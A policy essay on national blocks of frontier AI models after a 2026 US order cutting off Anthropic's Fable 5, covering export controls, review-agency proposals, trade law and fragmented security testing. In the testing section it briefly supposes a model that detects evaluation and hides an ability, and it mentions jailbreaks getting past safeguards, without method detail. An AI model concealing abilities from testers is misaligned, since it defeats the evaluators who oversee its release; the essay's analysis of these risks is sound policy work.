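How much the months are worth depends on what happens when the ability does spread, and people disagree about that. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisits an earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked as an open-weight model in April. The evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level in August without a visible disaster. After a wave of serious vulnerabilities came to light in October, Lambert largely stood by the claim but was nervous about it. Fasano and colleagues are more worried. In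 their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. (Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this result.)

Lambert's evidence doesn't show what would have happened in April without the delay. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared in August, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for four months. If little went wrong after that, one possible reason is that they had already fixed the worst flaws, in which case the delay worked.

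### Can export controls stop the spread?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue against denying access to chips and models. The United States tightened its controls on advanced chips for three years, and Chinese developers still moved closer to the frontier. In the writers' view, the controls may even have helped China by forcing it to build cheaper systems, which it then gave away. Blocking models also inconveniences people in a way that guarding enriched uranium does not. Hundreds of millions of people rely on models, and customers who lose one overnight learn not to depend on American suppliers. Graylin and Rosenwasser still grant that denial "deserves a fair hearing", since a model like Mythos could give an enemy real advantages against banks and infrastructure if its safeguards failed.

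The chip argument is weaker than it looks. A narrowing gap does not prove that the controls failed, because without them it might have narrowed faster. It is also unclear whether the gap in general ability has kept narrowing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an average gap of around three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. China's small share of the world's computing power suggests that its developers are still constrained, although their results suggest that they can do a lot with what they have.

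Graylin and Rosenwasser are right on the main point, however, because none of the estimates allows for a lasting monopoly. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the Five Eyes warning as the agencies' own admission that they can no longer confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. But a control that cannot stop the spread may still delay it. A government could reasonably seek a five-month delay if it had a plan for using the time and didn't have to cut off every customer to get it.

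### Keeping the veto but binding it by law

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for a more disciplined veto. Congress would set up an independent agency to review the security of frontier models, with CAISI as its technical core, and create a narrow emergency power to act on the agency's findings. Rasser treats these as separate tasks. Officials need the legal power so that they don't resort to laws that don't fit, as they did in June, and they need a credible evaluator so that they don't issue orders based on claims nobody has checked.

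Normally, the agency would conduct a 30-day review before release, with outside validation and written findings. If a credible and acute threat appeared later, the agency could conduct an emergency review in 72 hours and then impose a temporary order. It would have to give the developer a full written decision within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, courts could review the outcome, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline.

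The remedy would depend on what the agency found:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help with misuse | Release on conditions, with narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and compulsory fixes |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, a classified review and escalation to other agencies |

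Anthropic would have put the jailbreak that Amazon reported in the top row of Rasser's scale, while officials who thought it unlocked a cyber weapon would have put it in one of the bottom two. The scale doesn't settle that disagreement, but under Rasser's proposal an independent body would have had to settle it in writing. The restriction might not have ended any sooner, because Rasser's agency could leave a temporary order in place for up to 30 days before fully explaining it, which is longer than the whole June block. Most of the benefit would come from a narrower order that did not take both models away from everyone.

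Critics expect such an agency to fall under the control of the industry or of whoever is president. Rasser replies that this describes the present system, in which one company's private report to a cabinet secretary set off the shutdown of a competitor's models. His safeguards include fixed and staggered terms for the agency's leaders, public findings, conflict-of-interest rules and several competing outside evaluators. Congress would fund the agency so that it did not depend on industry fees, and it would expire unless Congress renewed it. These precautions are sensible, but fixed terms only help if a president cannot dismiss the leaders early. A permanent agency would also rule on every new frontier model, so if a company captured it, the damage would be much greater than in the two-week episode in June.

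Rasser argues that an agency could review a frontier model in 72 hours, even though developers spend months testing their own, because it would only be checking a specific claim against results it already had from the pre-release review. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, so it would have experience to draw on. The argument is convincing for a reported jailbreak, which testers can try to reproduce, but less convincing for a suspicion that a foreign group is already using one, because no test of the model can confirm that.

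A compulsory review could also slow American companies down. Rasser expects most of the 30 days to overlap with tests that developers already run, and argues that companies can plan for a scheduled review but not for a sudden shutdown. He adds that official approval could help them win foreign customers, much as FedRAMP, the American programme for approving cloud services, made it easier for federal agencies to buy such services. The comparison is imperfect because FedRAMP reassures American agencies about private suppliers, whereas many foreign customers now worry about the American government itself and may not find its approval very reassuring. Rasser hopes that a transparent process, subject to court review, would win back some of their trust, and that allies would eventually recognise the agency's findings.

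The agency would need far more money than CAISI has. Rasser says CAISI has roughly 30 staff. He cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year, which he compares to the price of an F-35 fighter jet.

Leicht worries about a less obvious abuse, in which officials with early access to a model keep prolonging the tests without ever forbidding its release. Rasser's deadlines would help, although he doesn't say whether a developer could release the model if the pre-release review missed its deadline.

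The plan also suits hosted models much better than open-weight ones, because patches, logging and narrower access all require control over the model after release. For an American open-weight model, the plan would depend almost entirely on the 30 days before publication. A Chinese developer that published its weights from Beijing could ignore the agency.

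## Does one country's block lead others to do the same?

Many critics of the June order worried less about the 18 days than about what other governments would do afterwards. Axios, in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), warned that the precedents could matter far beyond one company. The order could influence other governments in several ways. France, for example, might block an American model next year to follow Washington's example or to retaliate, or it might cite the order to defend a block of its own. It might instead respond by building its own model without blocking any.

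| Mechanism | What the other government does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Adopts a similar block after seeing the American one | Similar design or wording, and no earlier plan to do the same |
| Retaliation | Restricts American technology or withholds its own | A measure aimed at the United States that ends when the American block ends |
| Legal justification | Cites the American block to defend its own | References in court filings, treaty disputes or official legal advice |
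| Hedging | Builds or buys alternatives to American models | New money, contracts or laws beyond what it had already planned |

Timing alone is weak evidence for any of these, because governments announced AI plans every few weeks in 2026 and some were bound to come soon after the June order.

### Has anyone copied the June order?

As of early December 2026, no other government appears to have followed the United States in ordering a developer to cut off foreign users of a hosted model. Few governments could do so with much effect, because hardly any country outside the United States and China has a developer whose models foreigners would badly miss. Britain and Canada, for example, have no model comparable to Fable 5 to withhold, so the fact that they haven't done the same is weak evidence of restraint.

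China is a better test because many foreigners use its models. It proposed export controls on AI four months after the American order. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), citing the Financial Times, also describes the July consultations with Chinese companies, which came even sooner after the order. This timing is consistent with China imitating the United States.

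The contents of the Chinese draft do not suggest that it was a response to the June order. The draft does not restrict hosted access, which the June order cut off. According to the Financial Times report, officials also wanted to keep Chinese technology from falling under Western ownership, a concern unrelated to the dispute over Fable 5. The draft also updates an old list, and of its 40 additions, 12 concern solar power and five concern biomedicine, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

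Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country. The ministry would probably say that in any case, but the solar entries make the description more believable. Rivalry with the United States surely influenced the draft, as AsiaOne suggests, but that rivalry is much older than the June order. A later version that also restricted foreigners' access to hosted models would be better evidence of imitation.

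Defenders of the order can also reply that governments were blocking foreign technology long before 2026, so they did not need this American example to do it. China has blocked Facebook since 2009. India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020, and a month later Britain told its telecoms companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Several governments restricted DeepSeek in 2025.

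Washington therefore did not invent the practice, but those governments kept a foreign product out, while the June order withheld an American product from foreigners. That also had precedents. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) points out that the Biden administration's rule on AI chips had already put much of eastern Europe in a less favoured group than western Europe. The June order was new because it cut off, in a single evening, a general-purpose AI service that customers in allied countries were already using.

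### Could fear of retaliation prevent blocks?

Retaliation can produce more blocks, but the threat of it can also prevent them. A simple game shows how. Two governments each have a developer whose models people in the other country use. In every round, each government either holds back or blocks the other country's access. The pairs of numbers are illustrative payoffs, with government A's first:

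| | B holds back | B blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A blocks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they play only once, A does better by blocking whether or not B blocks. A gets 5 rather than 3 if B doesn't block, and 1 rather than 0 if B does. The same is true of B, so both block and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if neither had blocked.

Now suppose the two governments play the game repeatedly, and each holds back until the other blocks, then blocks forever. Let δ be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with the present one. A δ of 0.8 means a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 8 today. Ministers who expect to lose office soon might have a low δ.

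- Holding back forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ).
- Blocking now is worth 5 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Holding back is at least as good as blocking when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. A government that blocks gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, so the losses at least cancel out the gain if it values each round at least half as much as the one before.

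The result depends on each side being able to harm the other. Canada cannot pressure the United States by threatening to withhold a frontier model, so it would need to join with other countries or make a different threat. AI Frontiers notes that the supply chain for advanced chips runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so these countries would have more bargaining power if they acted together.

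The payoff of 5 for blocking alone may also be too high. The June order took the models away from Americans too, and gave foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) argues that a White House trying to coerce its allies could do so in less self-destructive ways than shutting down its most profitable companies. If blocking alone were worth less than the 3 from mutual restraint, a government would have no reason to block first, even without a threat of punishment.

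### What secret evidence does to the bargain

In the game so far, every block is a betrayal. But sometimes a government has a good reason to block a model, such as proof that hackers are using it to attack hospitals. If it keeps the proof secret, the other government sees only the block and can't tell it from one meant to help domestic companies or retaliate against a developer.

Suppose each of two governments faces a genuine emergency in 5 per cent of rounds and always blocks when it does. The chance that neither blocks in ten rounds is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 per cent. If each punished any block forever, their cooperation would break down within ten rounds nearly two times out of three, even though neither had cheated. Excusing every block that a government calls an emergency would be no better, because a government could then claim one whenever it wanted to block.

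A compromise is to punish for a while and then return to cooperation. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 that temporary price wars could hold together a cartel whose members could not see each other's sales. In the game above, two rounds of punishment would deter cheating if 2δ + 2δ² were at least 2, which requires a δ of at least about 0.62. Governments therefore have to care more about the future to forgive each other. The required δ would be higher still if the game included genuine emergencies, because mistaken punishments make cooperation less valuable.

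Evidence of its own would help a government decide whether to follow another country's block, and Britain had some in June. On the day Anthropic released Fable 5, Xander Davies of UK AISI wrote that the institute's testers had built a jailbreak within a few hours of getting access and had made "substantial progress" towards a universal one, according to The Stack's *Anthropic forced to switch off new models by abrupt export control*. This gives some independent support to the American worry about the safeguards, although it does not show that the danger justified a worldwide block. British officials were at least in a position to judge the American claim, but the order then cut off their testers too.

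### Can a state declare its own emergency?

A government that blocks foreign technology may also need to defend its decision under trade law. The main treaty for goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement. Its security exception, Article XXI, lets a state depart from its trade obligations by taking action that it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Such action must concern nuclear materials or military supplies, or be taken during a "war or other emergency in international relations".

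The United States has long argued that the words "considers necessary" leave the whole matter to the state that invokes the clause. In 2019 a WTO panel rejected that reading in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on their way to Central Asia, and Ukraine complained. The panel split the question into parts:

- **Is there a war or emergency?** The panel decides this objectively, and an ordinary political or economic quarrel is not enough.
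- **What are the state's essential security interests?** The state decides, but it must act in good faith and explain the interests clearly enough. It has more explaining to do when the situation is far from armed conflict.
- **Is the measure necessary?** The state decides this too, as long as the measure could plausibly protect those interests.

Russia won, because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency and the restrictions had a plausible connection with it.

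WTO panels took a similar approach in December 2022, when they ruled against the United States. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had challenged its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium, which it defended partly on the grounds that a worldwide glut of steel threatened American producers. The panels found that this was not an emergency in international relations. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had no members since late 2020 and so cannot hear appeals. The rulings therefore never became binding, so in practice a state can keep its block even after a panel rejects its use of the exception.

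If a panel applied the same test to a ban on an AI model, the government would have to point to a real emergency, but it would not have to prove that the ban was necessary. Widespread attacks by a hostile state's hackers might qualify as an emergency, though a single reported jailbreak probably would not.

A hosted model, however, is probably a service rather than a good. When someone in Toronto sends a prompt to a server in the United States, the service is supplied across a border, so it would come under a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Its security exception, Article XIV *bis*, has nearly the same wording, so a panel would probably interpret it the same way.

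The obligations themselves differ more. GATT generally prohibits restrictions on exports as well as imports, while GATS has no equivalent ban on restricting exports of services. GATS mainly protects foreign companies that want to sell in a country, rather than foreign customers who want to buy from it. The United States might therefore not need the security exception to defend the June order.

WTO rules would do more to discourage countries from retaliating against the June order than from copying it. In 2005 the Appellate Body found that the United States had promised foreign companies access to its gambling market and had broken that promise by banning online gambling services from abroad. A country that has made a similar promise about computer services could face the same argument if it retaliated by blocking American chatbots, although no panel has yet decided which category of service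 a chatbot belongs to.

The order adds little as a formal legal precedent. One state's conduct does not amend a treaty, and the United States had for decades claimed the right to judge its own security. But the order does weaken American objections to similar behaviour. If China suddenly cut foreigners off from a hosted Chinese model and cited secret evidence, American officials would find it awkward to complain. So far no government appears to have used the June order to defend a block of its own.

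### What allies said and what they paid for

Politicians outside the United States reacted strongly to the cutoff. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) quotes the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, calling it "another wake-up call". Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared it to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said it was "never a good idea to have one option", according to Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026).

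The British government tried to get an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The New Statesman (2026) concluded that even the closest allies get no exception, and added that a US–UK technology agreement was still on hold.

Most of the spending mentioned alongside these statements predates the order:

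- **The EU** announced its plan for technological independence on 3 June, nine days before the cutoff. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports a target of €422 billion in investment over a decade, but the Commission had not confirmed how to finance it.
- **Canada** launched its national AI strategy on 4 June, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026). BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* gives the cost.
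- **Britain** had already set up a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund. Mishcon de Reya, in *Who pulls the plug?*, noted that no British model competed with Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The fund will not change that soon, since Meta alone planned to invest about $125 billion in 2026, according to AI Frontiers.

Kerry also counts about 135 government-funded "sovereign AI" projects in some 46 countries. Kerry wrote this less than three weeks after the order, so the order cannot have caused many of them.

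The EU's main legislative response, the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, has moved slowly. It is meant to triple Europe's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, but it was still going through the legislative process on 18 November, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Nolan reports that only about a tenth of the cloud contracts the act covers would carry a strong European sovereignty standard. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expects the act's public purchasing rules to preserve the status quo. So even if the act passes, it may do little to reduce dependence on American suppliers.

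France announced that it would replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a domestic supplier and cited the Anthropic case, according to a Reuters report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. This is the clearest sign of a changed contract, and it counts as hedging, though Palantir's product is not a frontier model and France was already moving public bodies away from Microsoft. The same article reports Alex Stamos as saying that companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models, but he gave no figures.

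Japan's response was different. Its government and some of its banks had access to Claude Mythos by early June, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). A week after the order, the government drafted a revision of its national AI plan that calls for testing frontier models and cooperating with foreign agencies and developers. But Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the draft names Mythos as the cybersecurity risk behind the change. Japanese officials were reacting to what the model could do, not obviously to the American decision to withhold it.

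Some allies also moved closer to Washington. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Yet later that month the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. Reiners writes that the EU's senior digital official, Roberto Viola, asked above all for guaranteed access to American chips and models but did not get it. By September the EU had access to Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

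Allies want a substitute for American AI models in case of another cutoff, but they also want access to those models in the meantime. Austria, for example, urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic in Europe (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). That might reduce dependence on Washington, but Europe would still depend on Anthropic. Reiners also describes plans for the EU and Canada to bargain together and look for alternatives to American AI.

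Reiners thinks European fears of a deliberate "kill switch" are overblown, because the June order was a hasty response to a jailbreak. AI Frontiers expected little short-term economic harm. Both may be right about June but still underestimate the reaction, because customers lose access even when the cutoff is a mistake.

It may also be too early to look for new laws. Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance, and remembers foreign customers immediately looking for alternatives. The legal effects came later, when the EU's highest court struck down one agreement on sending personal data to the United States in 2015 and its replacement in 2020.

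### What happened with encryption and satellites

Two older American export controls lasted long enough for foreign competitors to respond. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption much like a weapon. Companies could generally export mass-market software only with keys of 40 bits or fewer, and in 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Foreign customers who wanted stronger encryption therefore had a reason to buy it from suppliers outside the United States.

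By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 used strong encryption. US export controls therefore did not keep the technology from spreading, though the count doesn't show how many of these products existed because of the controls.

The financial cost is harder to measure. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, predicted that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. The government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000, before anyone could check the forecast. American companies went on to dominate much of the software market, so either the controls did less damage than their critics feared or the government relaxed them in time.

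Other governments responded to the encryption controls in different ways. In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, but only after heavy American lobbying, so the agreement was more a result of negotiation than imitation. Soon afterwards, Germany helped pay for GnuPG, a free encryption program. France had restricted encryption at home for years but loosened its rules in 1999.

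Commercial satellites are the more worrying case for American companies. In 1999, amid allegations that American firms had helped China improve its rockets, Congress moved satellites onto the list of controlled weapons. American companies then needed State Department licences even to discuss many technical details with allied customers. A European manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, began advertising satellites without controlled American parts and sold some to Chinese operators.

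According to widely quoted industry figures, the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from about 83 per cent before the change to about 50 per cent in 2008. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents the manufacturers, estimated the lost revenue at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009. Congress allowed looser controls in a January 2013 law, and most commercial satellites came off the weapons list the following year.

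People disagree about how much of that decline the controls caused. The telecommunications crash of the early 2000s reduced orders, and European manufacturers were improving anyway. Customers also order only a couple of dozen large commercial satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts can change market share substantially. In a US government survey published in 2007, companies blamed the controls for about $588 million a year in lost foreign sales. That is less than a third of the association's yearly average, although the two estimates cover somewhat different years and products.

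Both controls lasted much longer than the June order. But a satellite operator needs years to change suppliers, while a software company can often switch AI models in days, so even a short block could lead customers to leave. Measuring the effect will be as hard as it was with satellites. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), developers abroad were already turning to Chinese models because they were cheaper. A fall in the American share of the market would therefore not by itself show that customers feared another cutoff.

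## What goes wrong when each country applies its own security test?

Separate national tests would do damage even if no government ever copied another's block or retaliated against it. Every test sometimes gives the wrong answer, so ten countries testing separately have ten chances to make a mistake.

### Ten countries, ten tests

Suppose ten countries each test every new frontier model and decide whether to allow it at home. For illustration, assume that each country wrongly blocks 5 per cent of safe models and catches 60 per cent of dangerous ones, and that their mistakes are independent of one another.

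If ten countries each run an independent test that passes 95 per cent of safe models and 40 per cent of dangerous ones, the chance that all ten allow a given safe model is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 per cent. At least one country wrongly blocks it the other 40 per cent or so of the time. A dangerous model stays available in four countries on average.

Now suppose the ten governments pool their staff and money to run one shared test, and all of them act on the result. The test catches 85 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 3 per cent of safe ones.

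| Outcome | Ten separate tests | One shared test |
|---|---|---|
| At least one country blocks a safe model | 40% | 3% |
| All ten countries block a safe model | Almost never | 3% |
| Average number of countries where a dangerous model stays available | 4 | 1.5 |
| A dangerous model stays available somewhere | 99.4% | 15% |
| A dangerous model stays available everywhere | 0.01% | 15% |

Which rows matter most depends on the danger. If a model gives harmful medical advice, the damage falls mainly on the countries that allow it, so the average is a fair measure. But an attacker in one country can use a model to hack hospitals in the other nine. Under separate tests, such a model nearly always stays available somewhere, so the governments that block it gain little.

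The last row shows the weakness of the shared test. When the shared test misses a dangerous model, no government knows about the danger. With separate tests, at least one government almost always finds it and could warn the others.

### Findings that stay at home

Suppose the ten countries keep their mediocre separate tests but tell each other the results, and all block a model once at least three have flagged it. They would then catch 98.8 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly block only 1.2 per cent of safe ones. Both figures are better than those for the shared test, although no single test has improved. Most of the damage in the example therefore comes from governments not sharing their results.

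The history of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, shows that a late warning can harm people. The manufacturer withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961, after doctors linked it to the defects, but it stayed on sale in Canada until March 1962.

AI testers have more reason than drug regulators to withhold their findings, because a detailed report on a jailbreak can teach people how to use it. However, the three-flag rule needs only a yes or no from each country, and even that is hard to get from a government whose test is classified, as the American one is. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion at which participants cited Anthropic's Mythos as a reminder of how much voluntary arrangements depend on continued information sharing.

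### When testers make the same mistake

The three-flag rule works so well in the example because the example assumes that testers make errors independently. Real testers' errors are probably correlated, since testers read the same research and often use similar tasks. A model that can tell it is being tested and hides an ability may fool all ten countries at once. Several countries can also wrongly flag a safe model together, for instance when their officials react to the same alarming news report.

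A simple way to include correlation between the tests is to assume that half the time all ten give the same answer, right or wrong, and the other half they are independent. The correlation between any two countries' results is then 0.5. A dangerous model still stays available in four countries on average, but the countries' results agree more often. The chance that every country misses it therefore rises from 0.01 per cent to about 20 per cent, while the chance that at least one country blocks a safe model falls from 40 to 23 per cent. The three-flag rule now catches 79 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 3 per cent of safe ones, which is slightly worse than the shared test.

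If the ten countries' tests were perfectly correlated, the countries would in effect be paying ten times for one test with a 60 per cent catch rate. So how well people are protected depends less on the number of testing institutes than on whether those institutes would notice different problems.

### The unilateralist's curse

The 40 per cent figure is an instance of a more general problem. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for the group, but each has only a rough estimate of the action's value, and each goes ahead if that estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful and each member has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one of *N* members goes ahead is

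1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

The chance that somebody goes ahead approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. In one of the paper's examples, the true value of going ahead is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so *p*, the chance that any one member goes ahead, is about 16 per cent. Somebody goes ahead about half the time in a group of four, and 82 per cent of the time in a group of ten. This happens even though nobody in the group is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone.

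Publishing a dangerous model's weights fits this description well, since one developer's decision is enough. National laws don't solve the problem because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, if everyone defers to national law, the same situation appears between nations, and the country that judges the action most favourably is the most likely to allow it.

The curse can also apply to blocking. The paper calls this "spoiling" and gives the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed, so the most pessimistic member decides the outcome. If each of the ten countries could switch a model off worldwide, at least one would switch off a safe model 40 per cent of the time.

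The June case was slightly different, because only the United States could switch off Fable 5 for everyone. A single decision-maker can still make a mistake but isn't subject to the curse. The problem could arise within one government, however. Several offices take part in the American review, and if any one of five could hold up a release, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so wrongly, a safe model would be held up 23 per cent of the time.

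Bostrom and colleagues say the problem is milder when somebody can undo the action. A government can lift a mistaken block, as the United States did after 18 days, but nobody can recall published weights. Countries that decide separately could therefore block too many safe hosted models and allow the release of too many dangerous open ones.

The paper's remedies include sharing information, holding a majority vote, and a kind of self-restraint that needs no communication. Before acting alone, each member should ask what the true value probably is if everyone else has considered the same question and decided otherwise. In the ten-country example, suppose one model in twenty is dangerous. If exactly one country flags a model and the other nine pass it, the chance that it is dangerous is only about one in 3,800.

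An official should be careful with that number because it depends on all ten countries having run equally good, independent tests. The United States escaped most of the harm from thalidomide because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at its drug regulator, kept refusing to approve the drug while it was on sale in dozens of other countries. She was right to hold out because the manufacturer could not supply the safety evidence she asked for. Many of the other countries had allowed the drug largely on the manufacturer's assurances, so their agreement was weak evidence that it was safe. A government can reasonably block alone if it has checked something others haven't, but it should hesitate if it has the same evidence as everyone else and is simply more worried.

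A reply titled *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people use the idea to discourage actions that usually turn out well. Bostrom and colleagues take this objection seriously and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War and would probably have lost a vote among colleagues with the same access. They answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures. A more basic problem with applying their model to governments is that it assumes everyone is acting for the common good. If a minister blocks a foreign AI system to protect a domestic company, better evidence about the system's danger won't change the decision.

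### The costs of running the tests

The example so far has ignored the cost of testing. Ten institutes the size of UK AISI would cost £660 million a year and need over 1,000 specialists, whom AI companies also want to hire. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp raised the same problem with international bodies that each had to find their own machine-learning experts. A second team may find a jailbreak that the first one missed, but ten teams running the same standard tasks would mostly repeat each other's work.

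Separate national tests can delay developers. If ten countries each tested a model for 30 days, one after another, the reviews would take 300 days. By then an open-weight model might well have caught up with the one under review. The countries could test at the same time, but then the developer would have to support ten groups at once, and using ten secure sites would give thieves more places to try to steal the model.

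If countries' rules differ only in strictness, a developer can comply with them all by meeting the strictest, although this is expensive. Contradictory rules are worse because no version of the model can satisfy them all. The European Commission can now demand access to an advanced model to evaluate it. If the United States repeated its June order, an American developer would need a licence before giving the Commission's testers access. Without a licence, it would have to break either American or European law.

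Other fields have had similar conflicts. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These are powerful greenhouse gases, so the treaty was promoting chemicals that other environmental agreements were meant to reduce. Governments took nearly thirty years to agree on an amendment that fixed the conflict. Cihon and colleagues use the case to show how separate institutions can work against each other.

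It is disputed how many of the differences between AI rules are real conflicts. Participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought that governments shared the same underlying goals and differed mostly in language and infrastructure. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, also finds that objectives are broadly the same everywhere, but that each jurisdiction has its own priorities and trade-offs. Both views can be right. Two governments that define "incident" differently can quickly agree on a definition, but they can't settle so easily whether privacy should give way to monitoring for hackers.

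### Lenient countries and countries without testers

When countries set different security standards, a developer can release a model in the country with the weakest one. This is easiest with open weights, because a model released in one lenient country becomes available everywhere. It is harder with a hosted model, because the developer's home government can still regulate the developer. Moving the laboratory would mean moving engineers and finding computing power abroad, and most computing power is in the United States.

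A company can save money by not releasing its model in countries with strict tests. Fritz and Giardini, who oversee the Digital Policy Alert database of digital rules, warn that companies may exclude entire markets to avoid working out how to comply. An excluded country loses the model's benefits, but attackers elsewhere can still use the model against it. Its ministers would then face pressure to ease the test, whether or not the test was right.

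Many countries have no testers. They can accept a foreign government's verdict, ban models without testing them or allow them all. They also have little bargaining power, because pre-release access is mostly voluntary and companies have less reason to offer it to a small market than to the UK. Cihon and colleagues argue that scattered institutions make this worse, since poorer states have to spread a few officials over many meetings. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* adds that countries that make AI and countries that only use it want different things from the rules.

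A shared security test designed by ten rich countries could exclude an eleventh country just as much as ten separate tests would. In the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, some participants said that small organisations and civil society groups already find it hard to take part in the work of ISO, the main international standards body.

### How much fragmentation is there?

Digital Policy Alert, which belongs to a Swiss-based foundation, tracks digital policy changes daily in more than 60 jurisdictions. Buza and Taha's *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (2026) summarises its main findings for October 2026 on AI, content moderation, competition and data rules, with a link to an official source for each. Fritz and Giardini report that the database recorded more than 450 policy and enforcement developments aimed at AI providers in a single year. They conclude that governments agree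 on principles but diverge when they turn them into national rules.

These figures are good evidence that governments are active, but weaker evidence that their rules conflict. If ten countries adopted the same test, the database would gain ten entries, but fragmentation would fall. In an earlier study, Digital Policy Alert (2024) came closer to measuring divergence by comparing the contents of eleven AI rulebooks, and warned that the market could split into isolated regional blocs.

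Economists have estimated what regulatory differences cost in related areas. The most relevant study is the OECD's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation*, which concerns rules on moving data across borders. According to ITIF's *Data Flow, Data Storage Prohibitions Could Have Sizeable Impact on Global GDP* (2025), the researchers combined a survey of businesses with statistical estimates and ran the results through the World Trade Organization's model of the global economy. They compared several possible futures with the present:

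| Scenario | Effect on global exports | Effect on global GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Every country fully restricts data flows | −8.5% | −4.5% |
| Data rules split along geopolitical lines | −1.76% | A fall |
| All regions converge on open rules with safeguards | +3.6% | +1.77% |
| No country regulates data flows | A fall | A fall |

The OECD attributes the result in the last row to a loss of trust. Without any rules, people would trust online transactions less, and this would cost more than the lighter regulation saved. Similarly, if customers avoid untested AI models, a credible security test could increase trade even though developers have to pay for it.

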